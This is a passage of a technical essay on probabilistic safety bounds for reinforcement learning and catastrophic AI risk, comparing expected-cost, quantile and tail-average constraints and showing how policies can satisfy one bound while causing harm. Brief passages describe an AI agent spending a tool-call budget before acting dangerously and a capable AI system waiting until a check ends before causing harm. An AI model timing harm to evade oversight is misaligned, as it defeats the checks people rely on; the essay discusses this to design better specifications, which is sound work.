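This matters for verification, where a bound has to hold under every policy still allowed. In the example, the worst mixture takes the gamble eight times out of nine and has a tail average of about 7.2. A checker that tried only deterministic policies would report 5 and certify a limit of 6, which a randomising policy could exceed. Expected costs and harm budgets don't have this problem, because a mixture's expected cost, or its probability of exceeding the budget, is the weighted average of the values for the policies it mixes.

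The same effect makes the designer's problem hard when there are several kinds of harm, each with its own limit on the tail average. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the problem is NP-complete for weighted reachability, though it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of kinds of harm. Their proof encodes logical puzzles in which each variable must be true or false. Each variable becomes a choice between two actions, and the limit on the tail average rules out mixing them.

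Harm can also be measured as a long-run average per step. With one kind of harm, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but a policy that has to meet two limits may need both randomness and one bit of memory. Without randomness, it may have to count an exponential number of steps, even in a model with three states.

The polynomial result doesn't apply directly to accumulated harm $L$, which is a different measure. If the modeller adds a counter for the harm so far, as with harm budgets, the final state determines $L$ and the result applies to the enlarged model.

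Meggendorfer's 2022 paper covers costs that accumulate until a run reaches its goal, with no time limit, and gives two exact algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case. The best policy may need exponential memory, because the right action depends on where the run's total cost will fall in the final distribution. If the total is sure to end below the quantile, the choice of action doesn't affect the tail average. If the total is already in the tail, the policy should minimise the expected remaining cost. Near the boundary, a safer action with a slightly higher expected cost can be better, and in Meggendorfer's example this may happen only after exponentially many steps.

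In tests on moderately sized models, the faster algorithm was often practical. For a wireless network protocol with 87,345 states, it took one second, the same time as minimising the expected cost. For a robot crossing a grid, with 12,796 states, it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for minimising the expected cost. The other algorithm, based on linear programming, ran for more than an hour on the grid and ran out of memory on the protocol.

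These methods rely on costs never being negative. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that if later benefits could cancel earlier harm, deciding whether a policy can keep the tail average within a limit would be at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which means deciding whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative. No general algorithm for that problem was known when the paper appeared.

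## What meeting one bound guarantees about the others

A regulator may ask for one kind of bound when a developer has proved another. The proof may still help, because a limit on one summary of the accumulated harm $L$ often implies a limit on another. Each implication below holds for any single policy, so if every policy still allowed satisfies a bound, every one also satisfies the implied bound. Some of the implied bounds are nearly exact for the 100-day chain, and others are useless.

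### Counting entries and counting visits

Let $H$ be a tally that adds 1 the first time a run enters a harm state and 0 at every other step. Its expected value is the probability of reaching a harm state, so an expected-cost bound on $H$ is the same as a probability threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) builds such a tally by splitting the unsafe region into an entry state with cost 1 and a permanent state with cost 0.

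When costs are discounted, the bound limits a weighted average of the probabilities of harm over all horizons, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ on a horizon of $h$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the average horizon is about 100 steps, but limiting the weighted average to 0.001 does not guarantee that the probability of harm within 100 steps is at most 0.001. Harm that first occurs at step 100 adds only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ to the discounted cost, so the guaranteed limit on that probability is $0.001/0.366$, or about 0.0027.

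Many models instead charge 1 for every step spent in a harm state. Let $V$ be the number of such steps. Any run that reaches a harm state has at least one, so $H \le V$ in every run and

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \mathbb{E}[V].$$

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Wachi and colleagues, cites a 2015 paper by Ono and co-authors that used this inequality to replace a probability constraint with a sum, which is much easier to optimise. It calls the replacement a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original one.

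The inequality overstates the probability by a factor equal to the average number of harmful steps in runs that have any. Suppose that in the 100-day chain, the day of the catastrophe and each day after it count as harmful steps. A run with a catastrophe then has 50.5 harmful steps on average, so $\mathbb{E}[V]$ is about 0.050, while the true probability is 0.0010. To prove a limit of 0.001 this way, a developer would have to cut the daily probability of catastrophe from 0.00001 to about 0.0000002. The inequality is much tighter for harms that don't persist. For example, the expected number of minor incidents is 1.0, and the probability of at least one is 0.63.

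### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality extends this argument to costs of any size. For any $x > 0$, $L$ is at least $x$ in the runs where $L \ge x$, and at least 0 in all the others. Averaging over all runs gives $\mathbb{E}[L] \ge x\,P(L \ge x)$, or

$$P(L \ge x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{x}.$$

The chain has an expected cost of 10.99. For $x = 10{,}000$ the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0011, close to the true probability of 0.0010. The inequality is exact when $L$ takes only the values 0 and $x$, and the chain is close to that case because most of its expected cost comes from catastrophes, each with a cost only slightly above 10,000. For $x = 1{,}000$ the bound is 0.011, eleven times too high. For $x = 4$ the true probability is 0.019, but the bound is 2.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

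Markov's inequality guarantees $P(L \ge x) \le p$ only if the expected cost is at most $px$. Lu and Yi warn that a policy with a small expected cost can still have a non-negligible probability of an unsafe run. The inequality rules this out only if the expected cost is small compared with $x$.

Markov's inequality also limits quantiles. If $Q$ is the $\tau$-quantile, no smaller budget is enough for a fraction $\tau$ of runs, so $P(L \ge Q)$ is at least $1-\tau$. Putting $x = Q$ gives

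$$Q \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{1-\tau}.$$

For the chain at the 99% level, the right-hand side is 1,099 and the true quantile is 4. The right-hand side is also an upper limit on the tail average, because the worst 1% of runs can't contribute more than the whole expected cost. This limit is fairly close to the true tail average of 1,004.

A bound on the tail average implies more than a bound on either the mean or the quantile, because the tail average is never smaller than either of them. If the tail average at level $\tau$ is at most $b$, then $\mathbb{E}[L] \le b$ and $P(L > b) \le 1-\tau$. For any $x$ above $b$, there is also a version of Markov's inequality,

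$$P(L \ge x) \le \frac{(1-\tau)\,b}{x}.$$

This holds because the runs with $L \ge x$ must all fit within the worst $1-\tau$ share of runs; otherwise the tail average would be at least $x$. With $b = 1{,}004$ at the 99% level, the formula limits the probability of a loss of at least 10,000 points to 0.0010, slightly below the 0.0011 limit that follows from the mean.

### From a probability to an average

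Going the other way requires a maximum possible harm. Suppose $P(L > B) \le p$ and $L$ never exceeds $M$. Runs within the budget cost at most $B$ and the others cost at most $M$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le (1-p)\,B + p\,M.$$

In the chain, $L$ exceeds 5 with probability 0.0015 and cannot exceed 10,099, so the inequality limits the expected cost to about 20, roughly twice the true value. A threshold of 0.001 on the catastrophe alone gives a much weaker limit of 110, because a run without a catastrophe could still have a minor incident every day, and $B$ therefore has to be 100.

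If harm has no maximum, a probability bound does not limit the average, since a loss of $C$ with probability 0.001 adds $0.001\,C$ to the average however large $C$ is. A finite model with a finite horizon always has a maximum, but it may be too large to give a useful limit. If harm is measured in deaths, the maximum $M$ could be the world's population of about 8 billion. A one-in-a-million probability of exceeding a budget of zero would then guarantee only that expected deaths are at most about 8,000.

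The term with $M$ disappears only when $p = 0$, which means the budget holds with certainty. The expected cost, every quantile and every tail average are then also at most $B$. One of the seven formulations in Wachi and colleagues' paper requires a budget to hold with certainty, but few models of a dangerous system could meet that requirement with a small $B$.

### Adding the variance

Cantelli's inequality uses the variance of $L$ as well as its mean. Write $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma^2$ for the variance. For any $\lambda > 0$,

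$$P(L \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a square. For any $u \ge 0$, a run with $L - \mu \ge \lambda$ also has $(L-\mu+u)^2 \ge (\lambda+u)^2$. The average of the left-hand side is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so the probability that $L - \mu \ge \lambda$ is at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(\lambda+u)^2$. Choosing $u = \sigma^2/\lambda$ minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

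The chain has a standard deviation of about 316, nearly all of it due to the catastrophe. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0010 on the probability that $L \ge 10{,}000$, which agrees with the true value to three significant figures. Elsewhere its bound can be weaker than Markov's, as a comparison of guaranteed budgets shows.

| Information used | Budget guaranteed for 99% of runs | Budget guaranteed for 99.9% of runs |
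|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution (the quantile) | 4 | 9 |
| Tail average at that level | 1,004 | 9,996 |
| Mean (Markov) | 1,099 | 10,995 |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | 3,155 | 9,998 |

No inequality based only on the mean and variance is tighter than Cantelli's if $L$ can take any value, including negative ones. Markov's inequality gives a better budget at the 99% level from the mean alone because it assumes $L$ is never negative, which is true of harm.

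Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training method called Canary on this inequality. To keep the probability of exceeding a budget $B$ within $p$, it aims for a policy with

$$\Big(\frac{1}{p}-1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (B-\mu)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu \le B.$$

Any policy that satisfies both conditions meets the harm budget. The training algorithm needs a cost for each step, but variance isn't defined step by step. Canary therefore adds the harm so far, $y_t$, to the state and assigns each step a cost of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$. This is the increase in the square of the running total, so without discounting, these costs add up to $L^2$. The variance is the average of $L^2$ minus $\mu^2$.

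When $p$ is small, few training runs exceed the budget, so a direct estimate of the probability is noisy, and an estimate of the tail average has a similar problem. Estimates of the mean and variance are less noisy because they use every run that has any cost. Tangri and Calliess prove, under several assumptions, that the relative error of estimates based on the mean and variance stays bounded as $p$ shrinks, while it grows for the other two methods.

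In tests on three simulated tasks, with $p = 0.02$ and 30 training runs per task, Canary's average probability of exceeding the budget was 0.002 for a walking robot with a limited battery, 0.011 for a robot avoiding hazards and 0.016 on a small frozen-lake grid. Constraining the probability directly gave 0.030, 0.060 and 0.041. Because Canary is more conservative, it performed worse, with a reward of 81 on the walking task compared with 203 for the direct method. On the same task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance predicted a probability about two million times too low, so relying on it would have been dangerous.

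On the walking and hazard tasks, all 60 trained policies violated the Cantelli condition. Most of them still met the 2% limit when measured, but the inequality did not guarantee that they would.

The method also seems poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The proof of bounded error assumes a fixed limit on how unevenly costs are spread among runs with nonzero cost, and a single catastrophe among thousands of minor incidents makes those costs extremely uneven. If 1,000 simulated runs of the chain contain no catastrophe, the estimated mean and variance are both about 1. With these estimates, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0001 on the probability of a loss of at least 101, which is a tenth of the true probability.

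### Replacing a probability constraint during training

Most reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by estimating how an expected sum changes when the policy changes. The probability that a whole run stays safe is not naturally a sum over steps, so researchers often constrain an expected sum instead.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) starts from the requirement that a run stay in a safe set at every step from 0 to $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It replaces this requirement with a lower bound on the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over all steps. Setting that bound at $1-\delta$ would not guarantee the original requirement. With 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, a policy could spend one step of every run in an unsafe state. The average would be 0.99, but no run would be safe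 throughout.

They therefore raise the required average to $1-\delta/(T+1)$, which is 0.9999 in this example. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, so the inequality for visits gives the original guarantee. The stricter problem has a solution if some policy stays safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta/(T+1)$. For tasks with no fixed end, they use discounted sums and guarantee safety only up to a chosen time $T$. This requires multiplying the allowed number of unsafe steps by $\gamma^T$, the same correction for discounting that an expected-cost bound needs.

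Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward the substitute can cost. In terms of the number of unsafe steps $V$, their starting point is that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{harm}) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[V] \le (T+1)\,\delta.$$

The last step holds because a run can't have more than $T+1$ unsafe steps. The best policy under the probability constraint therefore earns at least as much as the best policy with $\mathbb{E}[V] \le \delta$, and at most as much as the best with $\mathbb{E}[V] \le (T+1)\delta$. If $R_V$ is the best reward under the substitute and $R_P$ the best under the probability constraint, they prove that

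$$R_V \le R_P \le R_V + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the required average safety is relaxed. If $\lambda = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, using the substitute loses at most about 2.5 units of reward. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any way of choosing actions. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the possible loss only if $\lambda$ doesn't grow enough to offset it, and strict safety requirements may well make $\lambda$ grow.

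Chen and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the gradient of the probability itself, so training doesn't need the substitute. On a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit and a target of 95% safe runs, policies trained with the substitute kept to the limit in 89.0% of runs, while two versions of the direct method achieved 93.3% and 95.3%. Any policy that satisfied the substitute's tightened form would be safe in at least 95% of runs, so the 89.0% result shows that training failed to satisfy it. In a simulated car navigation task, the direct method had a higher reward (14.6 compared with 7.9) and more safe runs (99% compared with 89%), although the substitute's results varied widely between training runs.

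*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the substitute step by step. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, every step gets a credit of $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total cost minus credits must not exceed zero. The credits add up to $\delta$ over a run, so without discounting this is the same constraint on unsafe steps as before. The version used in training gives less credit near the edge of the safe set. Its net cost is never lower than in the original version, so the guarantee still holds. The researchers also tried constraining the probability directly, but learning tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was too sparse.

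A Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum body height, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to avoid moving obstacles. All training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran on the real machines without further training. In simulation, the walking policy broke its safety limits much less often than one trained without the constraint, and eventually reached a similar reward. On the squatting task, adding a simple penalty for unsafe states worked about as well if the penalty had the right weight. That weight varied between tasks, and there was no clear way to choose it in advance. The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

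These results are encouraging, but the probability guarantee does not cover them. With discounting, the paper's theorem limits the probability of an unsafe run to $\delta\kappa$ instead of $\delta$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}.$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. For the humanoid, with 500 steps per episode and $\delta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the guaranteed limit is 3.0. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 115. Both limits exceed 1, so neither restricts the probability. Dividing the allowance by $\kappa$ would restore the guarantee, but the drone's expected number of discounted unsafe steps would then have to be about 2,300 times smaller.

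## How a policy can meet a bound and still cause the harm

Where no useful inequality links two bounds, a policy can meet one and badly violate the other. Gaming a bound means meeting it with a policy that doesn't reduce, or even increases, the harm the bound was meant to limit. Most of the examples below don't require any intent to game the bound. An algorithm maximises some benefit subject to a limit, and the solution includes whatever harm the limit doesn't cover.

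### Five policies and three bounds

Suppose a specification covers 100 steps and has three requirements. The probability that $L$ is at least 1,000 must not exceed 0.0001, the expected value of $L$ must not exceed 10, and the 99% quantile of $L$ must not exceed 100. The last requirement is the same as $P(L > 100) \le 0.01$. Each policy in the table causes only the harm described in its row.

| Policy | $P(L \ge 1{,}000)$, limit 0.0001 | $\mathbb{E}[L]$, limit 10 | 99% quantile, limit 100 | Fails |
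|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $L = 20$ in every run | 0 | 20 | 20 | Expectation |
| 2. $L = 10^9$ with probability 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 50,000 | 0 | Expectation |
| 3. $L = 1{,}000$ with probability 0.009 | 0.009 | 9 | 0 | Probability threshold |
| 4. $L = 101$ with probability 0.02 | 0 | 2.02 | 101 | Quantile |
| 5. No harm until step 101, then $10^9$ with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Policies 1 to 4 each break exactly one bound, so no two of these bounds imply the third. Policy 5 meets every bound, although it has a 50% chance of causing a loss of a billion one step after the horizon.

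A policy can also meet all three bounds and still cause large losses within the horizon. A policy that causes a loss of 999 in exactly 1% of runs meets them, with an expected harm of 9.99 and a 99% quantile of 0. So does a policy that causes a loss of a billion with probability one in 100 million. By Markov's inequality, the limit on expected harm rules out any higher probability of a loss that large.

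### Raising severity within a permitted probability

Policy 2 easily meets the probability threshold because the threshold doesn't depend on how far above 1,000 the loss is. An engineer can produce such a policy by making a system more reliable. Suppose 1,000 independent controllers each have a probability of 0.0001 of failing, and each failure causes a loss of 1,000. The probability of at least one failure is about 9.5%, far above the threshold. The engineer replaces them with one central controller that also fails with probability 0.0001, but whose failure causes a loss of a million. The new design meets the threshold, but its expected harm is still 100, and a loss of a million, the worst outcome under either design, is now far more likely.

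An expected-cost bound would rule out both designs, but it requires assigning a number to every kind of harm. The alternative is to set a series of thresholds that become stricter as severity rises, but this requires evidence about very rare events.

### Staying just below the harm label

Even with a series of thresholds, a policy can cause harm that falls between two levels, just below the higher one, as the policy that loses 999 in 1% of runs does.

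Some standard training tasks reward the same pattern. In the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a simulated robot earns more reward the faster it moves, and each step has a cost of 1 if the robot is above a speed limit, however far above, and 0 otherwise. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses these tasks with a limit of 25 on the cost per episode. Apart from the effort of moving and the risk of falling, the robot does best if it goes as fast as it can for 25 steps and stays just under the speed limit for the rest.

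That is harmless in a benchmark whose designers chose the speed limit, but it matters if real damage rises smoothly with speed or if nobody knows exactly where damage begins.

A graded cost removes part of the incentive. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, has binary costs for speeding and for leaving a permitted region, but its height cost grows as the agent rises further above a threshold. An agent just below the threshold still incurs no cost.

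*AutoCost* (2023) tested a cost that starts earlier. It charges an agent for any step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard:

$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\; 0),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the hazard at step $t$. An agent trained with CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint, but its task reward suffered. The researchers tried several other hand-made cost functions, and none achieved both zero violations and a satisfactory reward. It's easy to see why this one was costly, since it charges for a harmless approach on the way to a goal. It also charges nothing for standing still right next to a hazard.

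Designers can instead create a safety margin by moving the label to a lower level of harm. The policy will then probably operate just below the new label, so the margin has to cover all the uncertainty about where serious harm begins. A wider margin also rules out more behaviour that would have been safe.

### Loading losses beyond the quantile

Most research on quantile limits is in finance, because banks use them. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date, while keeping the probability of ending below a chosen floor to at most $\alpha$. The investor can buy insurance against any state of the economy at the market price. Insurance against the worst states costs the most, because money is scarcest in those states.

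The limit restricts only the probability that wealth falls below the floor. The cheapest way to meet it is to insure the moderately bad states up to the floor and leave the worst states uninsured. When the limit binds, the uninsured states have a total probability of $\alpha$. Paying for the insurance leaves less wealth in every uninsured state.

One of their numerical examples has an initial wealth of 100, a floor of 90, an $\alpha$ of 1% and a horizon of one year. By their formulas, an investor with no limit would have about a 28% chance of falling below the floor, so the limit makes such losses much rarer. But in the worst 1% of states, an investor with the limit has about 11% less wealth than one without it. In the best of these states, wealth is about 40 instead of 45, and the investor with the limit never ends up between 40 and 90.

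Basak and Shapiro prove that, for a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, the expected loss from these extreme outcomes is at least as large with the limit as without it. In the cases they tabulated, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger with the limit.

They propose limiting the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices, instead of the probability of a shortfall. The investor then partly insures the worst states and has more wealth in them than with no limit. In many of their realistic cases, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the quantile limit as under the expected-shortfall limit, although the ratio depends on how strict each limit is. The extra protection lowers the investor's wealth in good states, and the risk manager needs a model of how large extreme losses are.

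Later work disputes how far the problem extends. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that it comes from static or dynamically inconsistent models and doesn't arise in dynamically consistent ones. Basak and Shapiro, however, report that their investor's policy keeps the same structure when the constraint applies repeatedly. The disagreement seems to depend on what the repeated check measures. A limit on the risk of the current holdings restricts how much the investor can bet at any moment, whereas a limit on final wealth doesn't restrict how the investor reaches it. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the possibility of price jumps also reduces the problem by moving the investor towards full insurance.

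Armstrong and Brigo (2017) argue in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that neither a quantile limit nor a limit on the tail average constrains a trader who shares in profits but can walk away from large losses. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) describe how such a trader gets around these limits in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*. The trader builds contracts that nearly always pay a small amount but lose an enormous amount with tiny probability, and adjusts them to satisfy whatever limit applies.

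The result for tail averages only partly applies to accumulated harm, because harm costs are never negative and so can't offset each other inside the tail the way a trader's gains can offset losses. A limit on the tail average of $L$ therefore restricts the policy, but it still allows a loss of any size if the probability is small enough.

Armstrong and Brigo recommend limiting a measure that penalises large losses more than in proportion to their size. For harm, one could limit the average of $L^2$. With a limit of 10,000 on that average, a billion-point loss could have a probability of at most $10^{-14}$, compared with $10^{-8}$ under the limit of 10 on the average of $L$. But the bound then depends even more on the rarest and least understood outcomes.

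### Mixing safe and harmful runs

Policy 3 causes no harm in 99.1% of runs, which keeps its average below 10. An optimiser can produce a similar pattern by choosing at random between a careful plan and a reckless one. Suppose the careful plan earns a reward of 1 and causes no harm, while the reckless plan earns 2 and always causes harm of 1,000. Under a limit of 10 on expected harm, the policy with the highest expected reward picks the reckless plan with probability 0.01.

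This is typical of constrained problems. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the result that, when an expected-cost limit binds, an optimal policy is generally deterministic except in one state, where it randomises between two actions. Randomising brings the expected cost exactly up to the limit, which no deterministic policy could do.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how much harm can vary under a bound on expected cost. At each step, the agent can go left, which earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. With a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 5$, this policy causes no damage in a sixth of runs and more than 10 units in about 13%. An agent that counted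 its damage could go left exactly five times for the same average reward and damage, so the expected-cost bound gives no reason to prefer either policy.

Random circumstances can produce the same pattern even when a policy's actions are not random. In their October 2026 study, Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies deterministically but gave every episode a new layout. They applied the budget of 25 to the average over the worst tenth of episodes as well as to the overall average. In the first part of the study, the worst-tenth average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget across all nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task.

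Only the CPO policy that averaged 19 met the limit on the average. A later test, in which the robot had to push an object, gave two more examples. One algorithm had an average of 20 and a tail average of 204, and another had an average of 8 and a tail average of 76.

All three examples had poor task scores, and both pushing policies scored about zero, so none of them accepted rare disasters in return for better performance. They show that an average can hide a bad tail, but they don't show an optimiser exploiting the average. A single training run with only one hazard in the arena comes closer to showing this. It had a high task score of 27.9 and stayed within budget in 90% of episodes, but the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 40.9. Its overall average cost was therefore at most 26.6, and probably within the limit.

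To test how much usefulness is lost by limiting the tail, Tetteh and Fleming trained 38 policies on two navigation tasks with four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint. On the first task, as the constraints tightened, the task score fell towards zero while the tail average stayed above about 130. None of the 17 configurations they evaluated in full on that task, including one with no constraint, had a tail average within the budget.

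Results were much better on tasks that required simulated robots to run below a speed limit. An algorithm that penalised the estimated tail kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of four such tasks, and still scored well on two of them. Lowering the limit on the average from 25 to 10 or 5 also worked in some single-run tests, with a lower score on one of the two tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can often finish an episode both safely and successfully. One policy did this in every evaluated episode of a running task. On a navigation task that involved pressing buttons, only 7% of episodes were safe. But all the successes in controlling the tail were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task may explain the results.

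### Spending a budget early

In Castellano and colleagues' example, a budget for each run removes the variation in damage between runs. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it causes 5 units of damage at the start of every run. The budget prevents anything worse, but it also makes 5 units the normal amount of damage.

A harm budget that only has to hold with high probability has another weakness, because it ignores the size of any excess. The limit $P(L > 100) \le 0.01$ counts a loss of 101 the same as a loss of a million, so once a policy's loss has reached 101, the limit does nothing to discourage further loss. A separate limit on larger losses, or on the tail average, would discourage it.

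When a bound covers only a fixed resource budget, an agent can use up the budget before it causes any harm, so the harm falls outside the bound. Suppose the specification limits the probability of a catastrophe during an agent's first 100,000 tool calls. If the agent uses those calls for harmless searches and takes its first dangerous action on call 100,001, it meets the specification. The agent need not have planned this, since it is normal to do research first and act on it later.

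The simplest fix is to switch the agent off when it reaches the limit. The formula then covers everything the agent does, but the shutdown may interrupt a task at a dangerous moment, and it doesn't stop harm from actions the agent has already taken. A second bound with a time horizon would cover harm that appears after the last call.

For harm budgets, Castellano and colleagues keep the remaining budget in the state and compute, for each action, the smallest budget that guarantees the run can finish without exceeding it:

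$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big].$$

The maximum is over every possible next state, however unlikely, and $d$ is 1 if the step could cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least $k$. This reserves enough budget for unavoidable damage later, but the agent can still spend the rest at any time.

The calculation requires knowing which events are possible, but not how likely they are. This makes it much simpler when every possible event is reasonably common, but rare events require many samples. With 100 states, 10 actions and a smallest non-zero probability of 0.00001, their formula requires about 1.5 million samples of each action in each state for 95% confidence. The guarantee also has to hold with certainty, so no action is safe under a budget of zero in the 100-day chain, where a catastrophe is possible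 every day. Tetteh and Fleming included the remaining budget in the state in four of their training runs on the first navigation task, but this didn't solve the problem there either.

### Deferring harm past the horizon

Policy 5 exploits the end of the horizon, and robots regularly do something similar by accident. In model predictive control, a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm with weakened motors that had to move a heavy load around an obstacle. An ordinary controller with a horizon of 6 steps, about a quarter of a second, avoided a collision in only 53 of 100 trials. In one trial, it chose a shorter path that looked safe within the horizon but led to a position it could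 not recover from.

Replanning doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. A new 100-step check at the start of step 2 would include step 101 and detect policy 5's catastrophe, but the first action may already have made it unavoidable.

A longer horizon catches more of these cases. With 15 steps, the ordinary controller avoided collisions in 84% of trials, but its planning time rose from 10 to 23 milliseconds. When a guarantee covers many steps, errors in the world model also have more time to accumulate.

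The standard fix is a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. In tests on a real arm with a virtual obstacle, a controller with this constraint avoided collisions in eight of ten trials, even with a 6-step horizon. The ordinary controller avoided them in three of ten.

The terminal constraint more than tripled planning time at the short horizon and usually kept the arm further from its target. Wang and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees safety if the set of safe final states is exactly right and the system starts inside it. They had to approximate that set with a neural network, so the proof did not cover the controller they tested. That controller had 83 collisions across all horizons, and 72 of them happened after the solver had failed to satisfy the terminal constraint, even though the arm was still in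 the estimated safe set when the solver began to fail.

When no plan meets the terminal constraint, designers often allow violations at a high penalty. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that this removes the guarantee. Others leave the constraint out, and *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that such controllers often work well in practice. It also explains that a robot sensing only its current surroundings generally can't certify safety forever without strong assumptions about what it will meet later.

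A probabilistic specification could require that, with high probability, the system ends the horizon in a state from which a known backup policy, such as shutdown, keeps later harm within a limit. This would reject policy 5 if the world model extends past step 100. Shutdown is a suitable backup only if it stops the harm. If an AI system releases a pollutant at step 90 that reaches a river at step 101, shutting the system down at step 100 won't stop the pollutant, so the specification has to count the release itself as harm.

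### Treating the permitted probability as an allowance

Basak and Shapiro's investor leaves uninsured a set of states whose total probability is exactly $\alpha$, because insuring more states would cost money. Any optimiser will tend to use its full allowance in this way when risk brings some benefit. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) found that raising the permitted probability of exceeding a budget also raised the actual probability under the recommended strategy. The paper treats this as an advantage, because decision makers can directly set how often the budget is exceeded.

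That is reasonable if $p$ is the risk that people want to accept, but it is a problem if a regulator sets $p$ as a ceiling and expects most systems to stay well below it. If ten developers each move from a catastrophe probability of 0.0001 to the permitted 0.001, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and all ten still comply.

Estimation error makes this worse. An optimiser that compares many policies near the limit tends to select one whose estimated risk is too low, because such policies pass the test more easily. The check should therefore use new data, as Lu and Yi's validation step does, even though this may leave the developer with no approved policy.

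A conservative substitute for the probability, such as Cantelli's inequality, can also leave a margin. On two of the three tasks that Tangri and Calliess tested, the margin came from the inequality itself, not from an optimiser that stopped early. The size of the margin therefore depends on the shape of the cost distribution rather than on a deliberate trade-off between safety and reward.

A more direct fix keeps the limit and also penalizes the policy for every unit of risk below it. The policy then takes a risk only if the benefit exceeds the penalty. Someone has to set that penalty, which again means deciding how much harm a given benefit is worth.

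### Deliberate gaming and ordinary optimisation

Most of these mechanisms result from ordinary optimisation, which increases uncounted harm only when that harm comes with some benefit, such as a shorter path, cheaper insurance or a higher speed. A small penalty for harm can therefore remove much of it. In Castellano and colleagues' example, two policies have the same average reward and damage, so even a tiny penalty on variation would favour the predictable one.

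When a policy breaks the limit it was trained to satisfy, as most of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation policies did, its training has failed, but it hasn't gamed the limit.

A developer might deliberately game the bound by choosing a convenient horizon, defining the harm label narrowly or assigning a low cost to a catastrophe. A capable AI system that knew about a check might wait until the check ended before causing harm. A small penalty is unlikely to stop an actor who gains a lot from the harm or doesn't care about it.

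For such actors, restricting the available actions may matter more than the choice of risk measure. Armstrong and colleagues found that a strict enough limit restrains a tail-risk-seeking trader if it applies at every moment and the trader can hold only the underlying assets. They argue that a limit on the tail average fails again if the trader can also use derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing contracts that have a tiny chance of a huge loss.

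Before adopting a specification, its designers can check for both kinds of failure by searching the world model for the most harmful policy that still complies. They should measure harm over a longer horizon and on a finer scale of severity than the specification uses. With a horizon of 101 steps instead of 100, this search would find policy 5 and its expected harm of 500 million. The search can't detect a harm that the world model leaves out, and a developer who games the specification may also build the model.

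## Which formulation suits catastrophic AI risk

Since a policy can get around each of these bounds, the choice between them depends on the kind of harm. No formulation does well on all four criteria that matter for catastrophes: whether the bound becomes stricter as harm gets worse, whether it makes sense for an event nobody recovers from, whether anyone can estimate the number it limits, and how much of the guarantee still holds if the world model is wrong.

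### A probability threshold for events that can't be undone

A plain probability threshold is easiest to justify when the harm state is something like human extinction. A threshold treats all harm severe enough to count as equally bad, but this matters little here because hardly anything is worse than extinction. It also avoids two problems with an expected-cost bound, which requires a number for how bad extinction is and makes little sense when no later runs can make up for the loss.

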